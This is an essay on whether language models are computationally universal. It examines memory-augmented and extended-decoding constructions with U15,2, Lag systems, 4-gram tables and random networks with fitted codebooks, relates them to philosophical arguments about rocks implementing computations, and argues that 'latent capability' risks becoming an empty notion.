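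Without the memory's unlimited storage, the system would be a finite automaton, like the model itself. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this point for any controller that has a finite number of internal states and can send commands to an outside tool. If the tool also has finite memory and accepts only a fixed set of simple commands, the two together are still a finite automaton, because one larger automaton could keep track of both. If the tool is instead an endless tape with commands to read, write and move, then for any given Turing machine, some controller can simulate it.

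That controller can be tiny. It has to store the machine's state, at most one symbol, and whether the next step is to read, write, move or print. For U15,2, there are at most 15 × 2 × 4 = 120 combinations, which fit in seven bits. Flan-U-PaLM's 540 billion weights are therefore almost entirely irrelevant to the system's universality.

The same frozen model could be part of a universal system or a very limited one, depending on how the surrounding program uses the memory. Cui and colleagues prove that a fixed transformer can do no more than a finite automaton if the program handles long texts by repeatedly replacing the older part with a short summary. Qiao and colleagues prove that even finite-precision transformers can simulate any Turing machine once they have a memory and a few simple tools, but in their proof the weights are again chosen to suit the machine.

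The parser does the addressing and counting. It replaces `@[@[i]]` with the symbol on the correct square, writes each new symbol to the correct location, and adds 1 to `i` or subtracts 1 from it. The model might well have done these jobs badly, especially once `i` had hundreds of digits. In their 2024 paper, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini concede that the earlier result "is weakened" by its use of parsers, which "offload computational responsibility from the language model".

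The result would be trivial if the surrounding program could do anything. Cui and colleagues note that a system that can run arbitrary Python code is universal whatever model it contains. Schuurmans partly addressed this problem in the 2023 paper by allowing the parser only operations that a finite automaton can perform. Adding 1 to a number qualifies, because an automaton can work through the digits from the right and only has to remember whether it is carrying. Nesting expressions to any depth would not qualify, so he limited it to two levels, as in `@[@[i]]`. He writes that these restrictions were meant to ensure that universality did not "follow simply from external processing capability".

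The restrictions still allow universal computation, because a finite automaton with an endless tape is enough for it. The parser and the memory can run U15,2 without a language model. A trivial program that returns every prompt unchanged can take the model's place, with the machine's rules stored in the memory under the names A0, A1, B0 and so on. In one cycle, the system copies the scanned symbol into a location called `s`. In the next, the prompt is `@[A@[s]]`. If the symbol is 0, the parser turns this into `@[A0]` and then into the text stored under A0, which is the rule for reading 0 in state A. The trivial program returns the rule, and the parser carries it out. This uses only two levels of splicing, so it stays within Schuurmans's limit.

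In the system he built, the model rather than the parser made every choice between rules, and all of its choices were correct. But the system's universality is poor evidence about the model, since a program that merely repeats its input could replace it. The evidence about Flan-U-PaLM itself is 29 correct replies to short puzzles, most of which needed only one comparison. A stronger claim about a language model would require a system with no parser and no external memory, which Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini set out to build in 2024.

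## Universal computation by decoding alone

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini describe a system that keeps everything, including the simulated machine's tape, in a single string of text. It doesn't use the parser or addressed memory of the 2023 system. At each step, a simple loop gives the model a small piece of the string and adds the model's output to the end. They prove that this is enough for universal computation, then test whether Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro can produce the required outputs.

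### Reading from the front of the text

Ordinary decoding drops the oldest tokens when a text outgrows the context window, so its memory is finite, while a universal machine needs unbounded memory. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens is equivalent to a Markov chain with on the order of T^K states. A Markov chain is a system that moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state.

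*Extended autoregressive decoding* starts from the other end of the text. If the window holds N symbols, the loop repeats these steps:

1. It gives the model the first N symbols of the string.
2. It appends the model's output, which can be one or more symbols, to the end of the string.
3. It moves the window forward by one symbol.
4. It stops if the output contained a halt symbol.

The string can be any length, and the window eventually reaches every symbol in it, including those the model produced earlier. Decoding is greedy. The model ends each output with a special token, which the loop discards.

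This procedure is the same as ordinary decoding as long as the whole text fits in the window. When the text is longer, the model's output goes to the far end of the string, which may be thousands of symbols away. This differs from training, where the model learns to predict the token right after its window. In the paper's words, the procedure "might seem peculiar".

### Lag systems

The procedure closely matches the *Lag system*, a model of computation that Wang (1963) introduced in *Tag Systems and Lag Systems*. A Lag system is a finite list of rules, each with a pattern of N symbols and an output. At each step, the system finds the rule whose pattern matches the first N symbols of a string, appends that rule's output to the end and deletes the first symbol. Extended decoding moves its window past the first symbol instead of deleting it, but the effect is the same because the window never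 moves back.

For any deterministic language model, we could list every possible window together with the model's output. That list is a Lag system that produces the same outputs as the model at every step. A language model under extended decoding can therefore do no more than a Lag system with the same window length. Conversely, a model can run a given Lag system if it produces the right output for each of the system's rules. We can therefore prove that a model is universal under this kind of decoding by finding a universal Lag system and checking the model on every rule, just as Schuurmans checked 29 prompts in 2023.

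Wang had already proved that Lag systems can be universal, but he did so by simulating a less familiar type of machine. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini translated Turing machines directly into Lag systems. This let them start from the small universal machine U15,2 and get a list of rules short enough to fit in a prompt.

### Moving the head to the left

The simplest useful Lag system outputs the first symbol of each window unchanged. The string ABCD becomes BCDA, then CDAB, then DABC, then ABCD again. The string works as a circular queue, and a computation can change a symbol as it moves from the front to the back.

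In the simulation of a Turing machine, each symbol in the string has three parts: the content of one tape square, the machine's state if the head is on that square, and a marker that helps move the head. A final symbol, #, marks the end of the tape used so far. The window holds two symbols.

Suppose U15,2 is in state C and reads a 1. Its rule is to write a 0, move left and enter state E. In the table below, 1C stands for a square that contains a 1 and has the head on it in state C, and the arrow means that the head has to move left from there. The string starts as 0 1 1C 0 #.

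| Iteration | Window | Output | String afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 1 | 0 | 1 1C 0 # 0 |
| 2 | 1 1C | 1 | 1C 0 # 0 1 |
| 3 | 1C 0 | 0E← | 0 # 0 1 0E← |
| 4 | 0 # | 0 | # 0 1 0E← 0 |
| 5 | # 0 | # | 0 1 0E← 0 # |
| 6 | 0 1 | 0 | 1 0E← 0 # 0 |
| 7 | 1 0E← | 1E | 0E← 0 # 0 1E |
| 8 | 0E← 0 | 0 | 0 # 0 1E 0 |
| 9 | 0 # | 0 | # 0 1E 0 0 |
| 10 | # 0 | # | 0 1E 0 0 # |

Seven of the ten iterations only copy a symbol from front to back. Iteration 3 writes the 0 and adds the new state and the arrow. On the next trip around the string, the window in iteration 7 contains a 1 followed by the arrow, so the output puts the head on that 1. Iteration 8 then clears the old mark. A leftward move always takes two trips around the string, or 2n iterations for a string of n symbols.

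### Why moving right is harder

Each rule rewrites the first symbol in the window based only on that symbol and the one to its right, so a square cannot change in response to its left-hand neighbour. A leftward move works because the square that should receive the head has the marker just to its right. In a rightward move, the marker is to the left of the receiving square, and it has already moved to the back of the string by the time that square is first in the window.

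An ordinary program would solve this with a variable that records "the next square gets the head". A Lag system has no variables outside the string, and the language model likewise starts each call with no record of the last one.

The solution is to send the message the long way around. A marker can move one place to the left on each pass through the string, so it eventually reaches the right-hand neighbour from the other side. The hard part is making it stop there. The starting square has the marker next to it in the window at that moment, but no rule can rewrite the second symbol in a window. The construction therefore uses several markers:

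- One stays on the starting square.
- A fast marker moves left around the string, one place per pass.
- A slow marker moves one place left each time the fast marker completes a circuit.

When the slow marker reaches the square just right of the start, the starting square sends a final signal. The fast marker has disappeared by then, so the slow marker stays where it is. The signal travels left around the whole string, reaches the slow marker from the right and turns it into the new head position. The paper compares the fast and slow markers to the second and minute hands of a clock, except that both run counterclockwise.

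All these circuits make a rightward move very expensive:

| Movement of the head | Iterations | With 5 symbols | With 100 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2n | 10 | 200 |
| Right | n(n − 1)² + 3n | 95 | 980,400 |
| Right, onto the end marker | n(n − 1)² + 4n | 100 | 980,500 |

Each iteration is a call to the model. The 2023 system needed one call for each step of U15,2, whichever way the head moved. At one call per second, a single rightward step with 100 symbols would take this system more than 11 days. The result concerns what the system could compute with unlimited time, and the system is too slow for practical use.

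A text used as a queue can be faster than this. Li and Wang's constant-size transformers, whose attention covers the whole queue, need O(s) tokens per simulated step, where s is the memory size. Their *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) reduced this to O(s^c) tokens, where c can be made arbitrarily close to zero by adding layers and attention heads. But Li and Wang chose the weights for this purpose, whereas the 2024 paper's method had to work with an existing model.

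### Why some rules output two symbols

Almost every rule in the translation outputs one symbol. Since the window also moves past one symbol, the working string stays the same length. The memory grows only when the head moves right onto the end marker. The machine then needs a new tape square, so the rule outputs two symbols: a blank square with the head on it, and a new end marker.

Without these rules, the system is a *linear bounded automaton*, a Turing machine that cannot leave the stretch of tape its input occupies. Longer inputs give it more memory, so it can do things that no finite automaton can, such as checking whether brackets match in texts of any length. But it cannot solve some problems that an unrestricted Turing machine can.

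It also lacks the unpredictability of a universal machine. There are only finitely many strings of a given length, so the system must eventually either halt or repeat an earlier string and then loop forever. We can find out which by running it for long enough. Wang used this kind of argument to show that halting is decidable for all Lag systems whose rules output at most one symbol, and he also proved it decidable for all systems with a one-symbol window. He then constructed a system with a two-symbol window and outputs of up to two symbols for which no general method can decide whether it halts.

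(One of Wang's theorems may seem to contradict the 2024 result. It says that halting is decidable if every rule outputs at least one symbol, which is true of the 2024 system. But Wang assumed that there was a rule for every possible window, so a system whose string never shrinks could not halt at all once it had a long enough string. The 2024 system can halt because it stops when no rule matches or when it produces a halt symbol.)

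Both new symbols have to depend on the same window, but one-at-a-time decoding moves the window after every symbol, so the second symbol would depend on different input. Cui and colleagues prove that a fixed transformer with a two-token window, appending one token per step, has exactly the power of a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the length of its input. If it can append up to two tokens per step, this memory limit disappears.

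### A table of short sequences is enough

The proof doesn't require a neural network. A *K-gram model* is a much older and simpler language model that predicts the next word by looking up the previous K − 1 words in a table of short sequences. A Lag rule that matches two symbols and outputs one is a sequence of three symbols, so it fits in the table of a 3-gram model. The rules that output two symbols need sequences of four.

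Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini show that a 4-gram model can simulate any Turing machine under extended decoding, and that a 3-gram model can simulate any linear bounded automaton. For the universal machine U15,2, the 4-gram table needs only about 2,000 entries. If the decoding loop can append only one symbol at a time, no K-gram model is universal, however large K is.

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2024) proves a similar result about training. Even linear next-token predictors, which are far simpler than transformers, can approximate any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently if their training data includes chains of thought. In both results, a very simple predictor can compute so much because it runs many times in a loop that keeps the intermediate results.

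The 4-gram result is strong evidence against treating universality as a sign of what a language model knows. With the right starting string, its table of 2,000 short sequences would run a chess program. Few people would say the table had a latent ability to play chess, since it would be the same if chess had never existed.

### The tests on Gemini and Llama 4

For the 2024 demonstration, the team translated U15,2 into a Lag system with 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. Sixteen of the rules output two symbols. Writing out the three parts of each symbol would have cluttered the prompt with brackets and commas, so the team used a *codebook*, a one-to-one translation between a simulated machine's symbols and a network's inputs and outputs. This one assigned each symbol a different pair of tokens.

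Each call to the model, gemini-1.5-pro-001, began with the same system prompt, which contained several copies of the entire rule table. The two symbols in the window followed, taking up four tokens. With the temperature at zero and all random seeds fixed, the model gave the right output for each of the 2,027 rules. The paper concludes that this model "is already a general purpose computer" under extended decoding. Its authors expect the same of almost all released language models, but they had not tested any others and thought that each would probably need its own prompt.

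Google has since deprecated Gemini 1.5 Pro, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, therefore tried again with Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, a Meta model with downloadable weights. The Lag system had 1,857 rules over 249 symbols, and 14 of the rules output two symbols. The team found the system prompt by automated trial and error, combining a description of the task with feedback about the rules the model had got wrong. The final prompt again contained the whole rule table, and the model applied all 1,857 rules correctly.

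(The 2026 paper doesn't explain why the rule set is smaller. The translation needs two double-output rules for each state that a rightward move can lead to. U15,2 has seven such states, which gives 14. An eighth would give the 16 rules of the 2024 version, and the misprint in the 2023 table, where state G moves right into state H, would create exactly one more. That may be a coincidence.)

Because the system prompt contains the rule table, the answer to every test question is already in the model's input. The model has to find the right pair of symbols among nearly 2,000 similar entries and copy what comes after it. Doing this without mistakes is an achievement for a language model, and the search for a suitable prompt suggests that it was not easy. But it is evidence of accurate lookup and copying, which a patient person could do with a printed copy of the table without knowing that it had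 anything to do with computers.

As in 2023, the prompt doesn't contain the algorithm that the system is running, which is in the starting string.

### Model, prompt or loop?

The 2024 paper describes its result as one about an "unaided" language model. Lewandowski and colleagues attribute universality to autoregressive decoding in general, and say that the Llama 4 result needs no external memory "beyond the operational string being processed". But that string is itself an external memory, because it can outgrow any context window and must then be stored outside the model. It is a very restricted memory, since the loop can take symbols only from the front and add them only to the end.

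We can see what each part contributes by replacing it:

- If we replace the model with a 4-gram table, the system is still universal. The table no longer needs a prompt, since it contains the rules itself.
- If we take away the system prompt, we have no reason to think that Gemini or Llama 4 would follow the rules.
- If we replace the loop with ordinary decoding and a fixed window, the system is a finite automaton, whatever the model and prompt are.

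Universality is again a property of the combined system, but this result shows more about the language model than the 2023 one did. A program that just repeated its input could replace the model in the earlier system, but here it would only copy symbols around, whatever the string contained. The loop never compares symbols, counts or chooses between rules. The model and its prompt have to provide those operations, even if the prompt supplies the rules and the model only looks them up.

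The phrase "is a general purpose computer" is therefore true of Gemini or Llama 4 in a particular setup, and it would be misleading to apply it to the same models in normal use. Some features of the setup are familiar. Chat services also put a fixed system prompt before the user's text, and their models also end a response with a special token. Other features are not. An ordinary chat program doesn't limit the model to two symbols of the conversation, start with the oldest ones and put the reply at the far end of a queue. When a conversation gets too long, coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex CLI can replace the older part with a summary, which is the method that Cui and colleagues proved to be the weakest of those they studied. (These tools can also run programs and write files, so they have other routes to universality, but those depend little on the model.)

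Unlike a transformer with hand-picked weights, however, this setup is not hypothetical. Anyone with access to Llama 4 could write the loop in a few lines of code and run it until they ran out of storage or money, or the model made an error. Llama 4's training may also be unnecessary, because a lookup is such a small task. Lewandowski and colleagues tested this by replacing the trained model with networks that had random weights.

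## Universal computation in untrained networks

The random networks were small and could not follow a written prompt as Llama 4 had. Lewandowski and colleagues instead searched for a way to represent the Lag system's symbols that would make each network give the right outputs.

### Fitting a codebook to a frozen network

The networks take in and put out vectors, so each of the Lag system's 249 symbols, plus a halt symbol, needs its own vector. These 250 vectors form the codebook. An encoder network turns each symbol into its vector, and a decoder network turns vectors back into symbols. The random network sits between the two, and its weights stay frozen.

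To test one rule, the system goes through these steps:

1. The encoder converts the two symbols in the window into vectors.
2. The frozen network processes them and outputs a vector.
3. A rounding step replaces this output with the nearest vector in the codebook.
4. The decoder converts the result into a symbol, which should be the one that the rule specifies.
5. The network continues until it outputs the halt symbol, which should come next for most rules and after a second symbol for the other 14.

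The outputs go back into the string as later inputs, so without the rounding, small errors could build up over a long run.

When some of the outputs are wrong, training adjusts the encoder and decoder. Each adjustment takes all 1,857 rules into account, and the team allowed at most 20,000 adjustments per run. They tried three kinds of network:

| Network | How it processes the window |
|---|---|
| Attention | Uses random weights to compute queries, keys and values for eight attention heads |
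| Recurrent | Reads one vector at a time and uses random weights to update a running state |
| Meta-gradient | Uses the weights of a small linear network as its running state, changes them by gradient descent as it reads, and resets them to their random starting values before the next window |

Each kind needed a certain minimum size to get all 1,857 rules right. With vectors of 64 numbers, all three kinds did so in every run, across 30 random initializations, and some runs needed only about 1,000 adjustments. From there, the proof is the same induction as for Llama 4.

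### Programmability

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training "does not give rise to computational expressiveness". In their view, it adds *programmability*, the ease of finding a prompt that makes a model behave as wanted. People can direct a trained model in English, but to direct a random network they first have to find a codebook by optimization.

The paper applies this idea to most of what developers do after pre-training. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback let a short, ordinary request produce behaviour that would otherwise need a carefully engineered prompt. Reasoning models, which generate a long chain of thought before they answer, in effect search for better prompts on their own. The paper also argues that, because language models are universal, studies in which they failed at planning or logic show only that nobody found the right prompt.

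The claim about computational power is correct in a narrow sense. Under extended decoding, a trained model can compute no more functions than a random network with a suitable codebook, or than the 4-gram table of about 2,000 entries. But this doesn't mean that better prompting could fix every failure. Most of those studies used models with ordinary decoding and a fixed window. Such a model is a finite automaton, so there are tasks it cannot do with any prompt.

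The paper also doesn't measure programmability, and its demonstrations show little difference between Llama 4 and the random network in this respect. To sort a list on the universal system built from Llama 4, someone has to translate a sorting algorithm into 0s and 1s for U15,2, then translate those into Lag symbols. They would have to do the same with the random network once it has its codebook. Llama 4's command of English helped the team find a system prompt, but it doesn't help anyone program the resulting machine. Llama 4's advantage is that a user can just ask it to sort a list, and the universality proof doesn't explain why that works.

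### What the codebook and the network each contribute

Lewandowski and colleagues describe the random networks as "completely untrained". This description depends on treating the codebook as separate from the model. In an ordinary language model, the vectors that represent tokens, called embeddings, are part of the weights, and developers train them along with the rest. Zhong and Andreas (2024) had already run similar experiments in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, and call the method "embedding-only training".

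A much simpler function than a neural network can show how a codebook works. Suppose that the frozen part of a system can only multiply two numbers, and that we want it to follow rules about the symbols A and B. We can choose which number stands for each symbol:

| Codebook | A and A | A and B | B and B | Rule that the system follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = −1 | 1, so A | −1, so B | 1, so A | B if the symbols differ |
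| A = 0, B = 1 | 0, so A | 0, so A | 1, so B | B if both symbols are B |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 1, so A | 0, so B | 0, so B | B if either symbol is B |

Multiplication is the same in every row, so the codebook alone determines which rule the system follows. But the frozen function, here multiplication, limits which rules are possible. If A and B stand for different numbers, for example, multiplication can't give A for two Bs and B in the other cases.

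The codebook in the experiment had a lot of freedom to select. Lewandowski and colleagues don't say how many adjustable numbers it contains, but the calculation is simple: 250 symbols times 64 numbers is 16,000, or more than eight for each of the 1,857 rules. (The encoder may have more weights than that, but after training only the 250 vectors it produces matter.)

This supports the view that the codebook carries the rule table. The team drew the network's weights at random, without any reference to U15,2. They fitted only the codebook to the rules, using the complete table. A different random network works just as well with its own codebook, whereas a random codebook would almost certainly get most of the rules wrong. On this view, the table was in the prompt with Llama 4 and is spread across 16,000 numbers here.

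But a codebook can't apply a rule. The encoder converts one symbol at a time and gives it the same vector wherever it appears, while many of the rules depend on both symbols in the window, so the network has to combine them. Each symbol also has its own vector, so the codebook can't simplify the network's task by merging symbols that should be treated alike. Finally, the codebook is fixed before the run starts and doesn't grow with the input. The same 250 vectors are used to sort ten names or ten million, so they can't contain the sorted list.

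Both arguments are sound, but they concern different parts of the system. The codebook determines which rules the system follows, and the network does the combining that any such rules would need. It is still unclear how much structure the network supplies. It might contribute useful operations, or it might just scramble its inputs thoroughly enough for a flexible codebook to pick out any table.

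Zhong and Andreas froze the inner layers of small transformers at their random initial values and trained only the embeddings and the output layer, which converts the final vector into scores for each token. The transformers with vectors of 1,024 numbers scored 100% on all four of the study's algorithmic tasks: addition modulo 199, adding ten-digit numbers, finding a value earlier in a text, and checking whether brackets balance.

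Memorization cannot explain these results. The bracket task uses only four tokens, two for brackets and two for answers, and the networks still scored 100% when the researchers trained only the vectors for those tokens. Those vectors contain 8,192 numbers, too few to store an answer for each of the more than 10¹⁸ possible strings of 60 brackets, the longest length in the study. The addition task was tested on pairs of numbers that were not in the training data. The random layers must have been doing something useful that could be exploited by training the embeddings.

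Transformers with only their embeddings trained were much less useful when there was no pattern to exploit. In another test, Zhong and Andreas assigned a random number to each of 262,144 pairs of numbers and had transformers memorize the list. Fully trained transformers got 80.5% of the answers right and stored 2.88 bits per trained parameter, compared with 4.5% and 0.41 bits when only the embeddings were trained.

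At that rate of 0.41 bits each, the codebook's 16,000 numbers would hold about 6,600 bits. Picking one symbol out of 250 takes about eight bits, so a table of 1,857 arbitrary rules would need about 15,000. This suggests that the codebook relied on regularities in the table, such as the many rules that copy a symbol unchanged, rather than storing the rules as unrelated facts. But the comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different networks and tasks, and the rate could be higher for a short list. A better test would be to shuffle the outputs of the 1,857 rules and see whether a codebook was still as easy to find. Another would be to leave some rules out of training and check whether the network got them right anyway. Lewandowski and colleagues report neither test, and didn't need to, since their proof requires only that every rule comes out right.

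Zhong and Andreas's results also count against the idea that training mainly improves the interface. If it did, a network with a well-trained interface and random layers should come close to a fully trained one. On modular addition with vectors of only 16 numbers, a fully trained network scored 97.2% and one with embedding-only training scored 1.3%. On a collection of simple children's stories, a random transformer with about 10 million trainable numbers predicted text only about as well as a fully trained one with 0.7 million. Its sentences were mostly grammatical but made little sense. Defenders of the programmability view could correctly reply that the random network could still run a program that writes good stories under extended decoding, but someone would have to supply that program, including everything it needs to know about stories.

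### Rocks that run programs

Philosophers had a similar argument about physical objects decades earlier. If we can freely choose how to match an object's states to the steps of a computation, almost anything seems to count as a computer.

Hilary Putnam gave a detailed version in his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets it out and criticizes it. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can give its states during each of the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 a different label, s1 to s7. A finite automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, can go through the sequence ABABABA. If we count s1, s3, s5 and s7 as A, and s2, s4 and s6 as B, the rock goes through the same sequence. This method works for any automaton that takes no input, so Putnam concluded that every ordinary physical object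 implements every such automaton. He meant this as an objection to the theory that having a mind is a matter of running the right program, because the theory would then imply that a rock has a mind.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle makes the same kind of claim about the wall behind him. Some pattern of molecular movements in it matches the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time, so by the standard definition of computation the wall is running WordStar. He concedes that a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, for example by requiring causal relations between the program's states or "programmability and controllability". His deeper objection is that something is a 0 or a 1 only because someone treats it as one, so being a symbol is not a physical feature like mass. If this is right, it applies equally to a laptop, Llama 4 and a random network,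 so it gives no reason to treat the random network differently.

Chalmers replies that Putnam's rock only reproduces one sequence of states. To implement an automaton, an object has to meet a counterfactual condition for every state of the automaton. If the object were in a physical state matching that one, it would go on to a physical state matching the automaton's next state. The rock fails because slightly different weather might have sent it into a state with no label. It also fails because nothing in it corresponds to the states that the automaton didn't enter during those seven minutes.

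Chalmers then shows that this requirement is still too weak for automata without input. An object with a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings meets it for every such automaton. At one dial setting, the clock's states can match one sequence of the automaton's states, and each other setting can start another sequence to cover the remaining states. Adding input helps less than one might expect, because a device that always outputs 0 would count as testing for prime numbers and ignoring the answer, provided it had a dial and kept a record of its inputs.

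He solves this by requiring the object's parts to match the machine's. A Turing machine's state includes the symbol on each square of its tape, so an object that implements the machine must have a separate part for each square. The parts must be able to vary independently, and each must change in the right way for every combination of the others' states. Cheating is still possible in theory, but only if each part records the state of every part at every step. With three parts, the records would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer after 100 steps.

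In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) answers Chalmers by defending a weaker claim, that over a limited period any object exposed to its surroundings reproduces the sequence of states from one run of a program. That may be enough for Bishop's argument against computational theories of the mind, but it is not enough for universality. A universal machine has to give the right result for every program and input, including those nobody has run.

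### Why the codebook is better than a list of labels

Lewandowski and colleagues' procedure resembles Putnam's in that they chose the computation first and then looked for a mapping that would make the network fit it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, Jack Copeland objected in 1996 that in arguments like Putnam's, the person who constructs the mapping does the work that the object is supposed to do.

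Fitting a mapping to a computation isn't always a mistake. Engineers choose which voltages count as 0 and 1 so that their circuits give the right results. The problem with Putnam's mapping is that it needs a new entry for every step. To label the rock's states during an eighth minute, someone has to work out what the automaton does next. A program that runs for a billion steps needs a billion labels, and working them all out requires running the program.

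The codebook has 250 entries, fixed in advance by training, however long the run is. Encoding a starting string doesn't require knowing how the computation will turn out, because the network and the decoding loop produce each new step. The encyclopedia describes a proposal by Anderson and Piccinini (2024) that makes a similar distinction. They require that a physical state carry no more information about the course of a computation than the computational state it stands for. The rock's state fails this test because it indicates the time, and therefore how far the run has got. The codebook vector for a symbol passes because it is the same at step 7 and step 7 million.

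The 1,857 checks also give the system the counterfactual support that the rock lacks. The team tested every rule of the Lag system, whether or not a particular run would use it, rather than observing one run and matching labels to it afterward. If someone changed a symbol in the starting string, the system would still respond as the rules require, because the team checked its response to every pair of symbols that has a rule. The string also has the separate parts that Chalmers asks for, since each symbol has its own place and can vary independently of the others. The string grows only when the simulated machine needs more tape.

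By Chalmers's standard, then, the complete system carries out universal computation. But before the team trained the codebook, nothing about the random network singled out U15,2 from the many other rule tables it might have followed with a different codebook.

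## The argument that "latent" becomes an empty word

Researchers rarely define a latent capability, but they usually test for one by looking for a prompt that works. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) observes that researchers often judge whether a model has a capability by whether it can do tasks that seem to require it. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026), for example, collected 300 responses from three models to ten kinds of task and looked for solutions without an ordinary cause, such as divine intervention or an unexplained coincidence. It found none. The researchers then tried 90 prompts designed to extract such solutions, and the models could produce them. The study concludes that the models had the capability all along but did not express it by default.

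This is plausible, since stories about miracles are common in training data. But the inference relies on the general principle that a model has a skill if some prompt brings it out. Given the universality results, far too many skills would meet that condition.

### The interpreter argument

An *interpreter* is a system that carries out whatever program someone gives it. A universal system is an interpreter for every program, which leads to the following argument:

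1. A skill is latent in a system if some prompt would make the system show it.
2. For every computable skill, a universal system has a prompt that would make it show that skill.
3. Therefore, every computable skill is latent in every universal system.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Many researchers seem to use the definition in premise 1, and premise 2 is a theorem for systems such as Llama 4 under extended decoding.

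Printing any given finite text is a computable skill, because a program can contain the text and print it. Some prompt would therefore make the system print the correct results of next year's elections, and another would make it print incorrect ones. By premise 1, the system then has a latent ability to report the results correctly and a latent ability to get them wrong, which is not what people mean when they call a skill latent.

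### The learner argument

A *general learner* works out how to do many different new tasks from examples or feedback, without anyone giving it the program. If a language model is a learner of this kind, a different argument leads to a similar conclusion:

1. The model's weights implement a learning algorithm.
2. Whatever the model learns from a prompt is an output of that algorithm.
3. If an algorithm is in the weights, its outputs were latent in the weights.
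4. Therefore, whatever the model learns from a prompt was latent in the weights all along.

Premise 3 is the doubtful one, because an algorithm's output also depends on its input. People learn a new card game with brains they already had, but the rules come from whoever teaches them.

Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, discusses a similar argument about people. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can acquire a new concept by testing hypotheses, because testing a hypothesis about grandmothers already requires the concept of a grandmother. He concluded that any concept people cannot build out of others must be innate, including the concept of a carburetor.

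In reply, Perfors separates the hypotheses a learner could represent, its "latent hypothesis space", from those it is actually considering. The latent space is like the set of all documents that an English typewriter could produce with unlimited paper. It includes *The Tempest* but no poems in Russian, and a typed copy of the play is obviously different from a machine that could type one. Every learner needs a latent space, and any process that added hypotheses to it would have its own built-in range of possible results. Perfors therefore calls Fodor's point "true but trivial".

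The learner argument likewise applies to every learner, including every human, so it doesn't distinguish language models from other learners. But it allows for limits, because a learner may be unable to acquire some skills, just as the typewriter cannot produce Russian letters.

### Why an interpreter need not be a learner

The universality results support only the interpreter argument. To make an interpreter check whether brackets balance, someone has to write a bracket-checking program. A learner is given texts labelled "balanced" or "unbalanced" and has to find the rule. The 4-gram table can run a bracket-checking program but can't find one. It could run a learning algorithm if the starting string contained one, but then the algorithm would be in the string, so premise 1 of the learner argument would be false of the table.

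There is also a mathematical difference. A universal interpreter exists, but a universal learner is impossible. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof, adapted from an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. The learner's task is to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s by giving a probability for each possible next symbol. It learns the sequence if the probability it gives to the correct symbol approaches 1. Suppose that some computable predictor learns every computable sequence. We can then build a sequence by repeating two steps:

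1. Run the predictor on the sequence so far.
2. Add a symbol to which it gave a probability of 0.5 or less.

This sequence is computable, because the predictor is. But the predictor never gives the correct symbol a probability above 0.5, so it never learns the sequence, which contradicts the assumption.

For example, a simple predictor might estimate the probability of a 1 as (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of 1s among the n symbols so far. If we choose 0 to break ties, the procedure produces 010101... A Turing machine needs only two rules to print this sequence, yet the predictor never does better on it than a coin toss. A predictor that checked for alternation would learn it easily, but the procedure would then produce a different sequence that the new predictor couldn't learn.

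A universal interpreter avoids this problem because it doesn't always have to give an answer. When it runs a program that never halts, it never halts either, but a predictor has to output a probability at every step.

The proof rules out only a learner that succeeds on every computable pattern. A system might still learn many tasks from examples, and researchers have to test whether trained language models do.

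### Trivial, untestable or true of every model

A *vacuous claim* is one that no possible observation would count against. *Falsifiability*, a chapter of Karl Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, explains that a theory's assertions are only about the observations it rules out, so a theory that rules out nothing gives us no information about what we will observe. The claim that a skill is latent can be empty in three ways, which are easy to confuse.

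The claim that a capability is latent in a universal system may be trivially true. The proof of universality already shows that, for any computable skill, some prompt would bring it out, so experiments on the system can neither strengthen nor weaken the claim.

The claim that a model has a latent capability may be impossible to test, even if the model isn't universal. If 1,000 prompts fail, the next one might work. In an appendix to *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper discusses a claim of the same form, that some series of Latin couplets makes the Devil appear if recited in the right way at the right time and place. One successful recital would verify this claim, but no number of failures could refute it. Popper believes it is false, which shows that an untestable claim need not be trivially true. Under extended decoding, it can be impossible to rule out even a single prompt, since no general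 method can determine whether a long run will ever produce an answer.

Finally, the claim may be true of every model. In the interpreter argument's sense, Llama 4, a random network with a suitable codebook and the 4-gram table all have a latent ability to play chess. A claim can have this defect without the other two. For example, the claim that a model can repeat a word from its prompt is easy to test and could be false, but it is true of almost every language model, so testing it wouldn't help anyone choose between them. This defect matters most for safety. A developer may want to know whether a new model has a dangerous skill that the previous one lacked, and can't learn this from a sense of "latent" in which both models have every skill.

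The learner argument has a milder version of these problems. It counts everything a model learns from a prompt as latent, so it cannot separate skills the model already had from skills the examples supplied. But it doesn't imply that a model can learn everything, so some models can still be better learners than others.

### Blaming the prompt

The same reasoning complicates claims that a model *lacks* a skill. Lewandowski and colleagues think researchers can in principle blame the prompt when a model fails at planning. If a study concludes that language models cannot plan, meaning that no prompt would work, its conclusion is false of every universal system, whatever the experiments found. Even if a model might not be universal, its defenders can blame the prompt after every failure.

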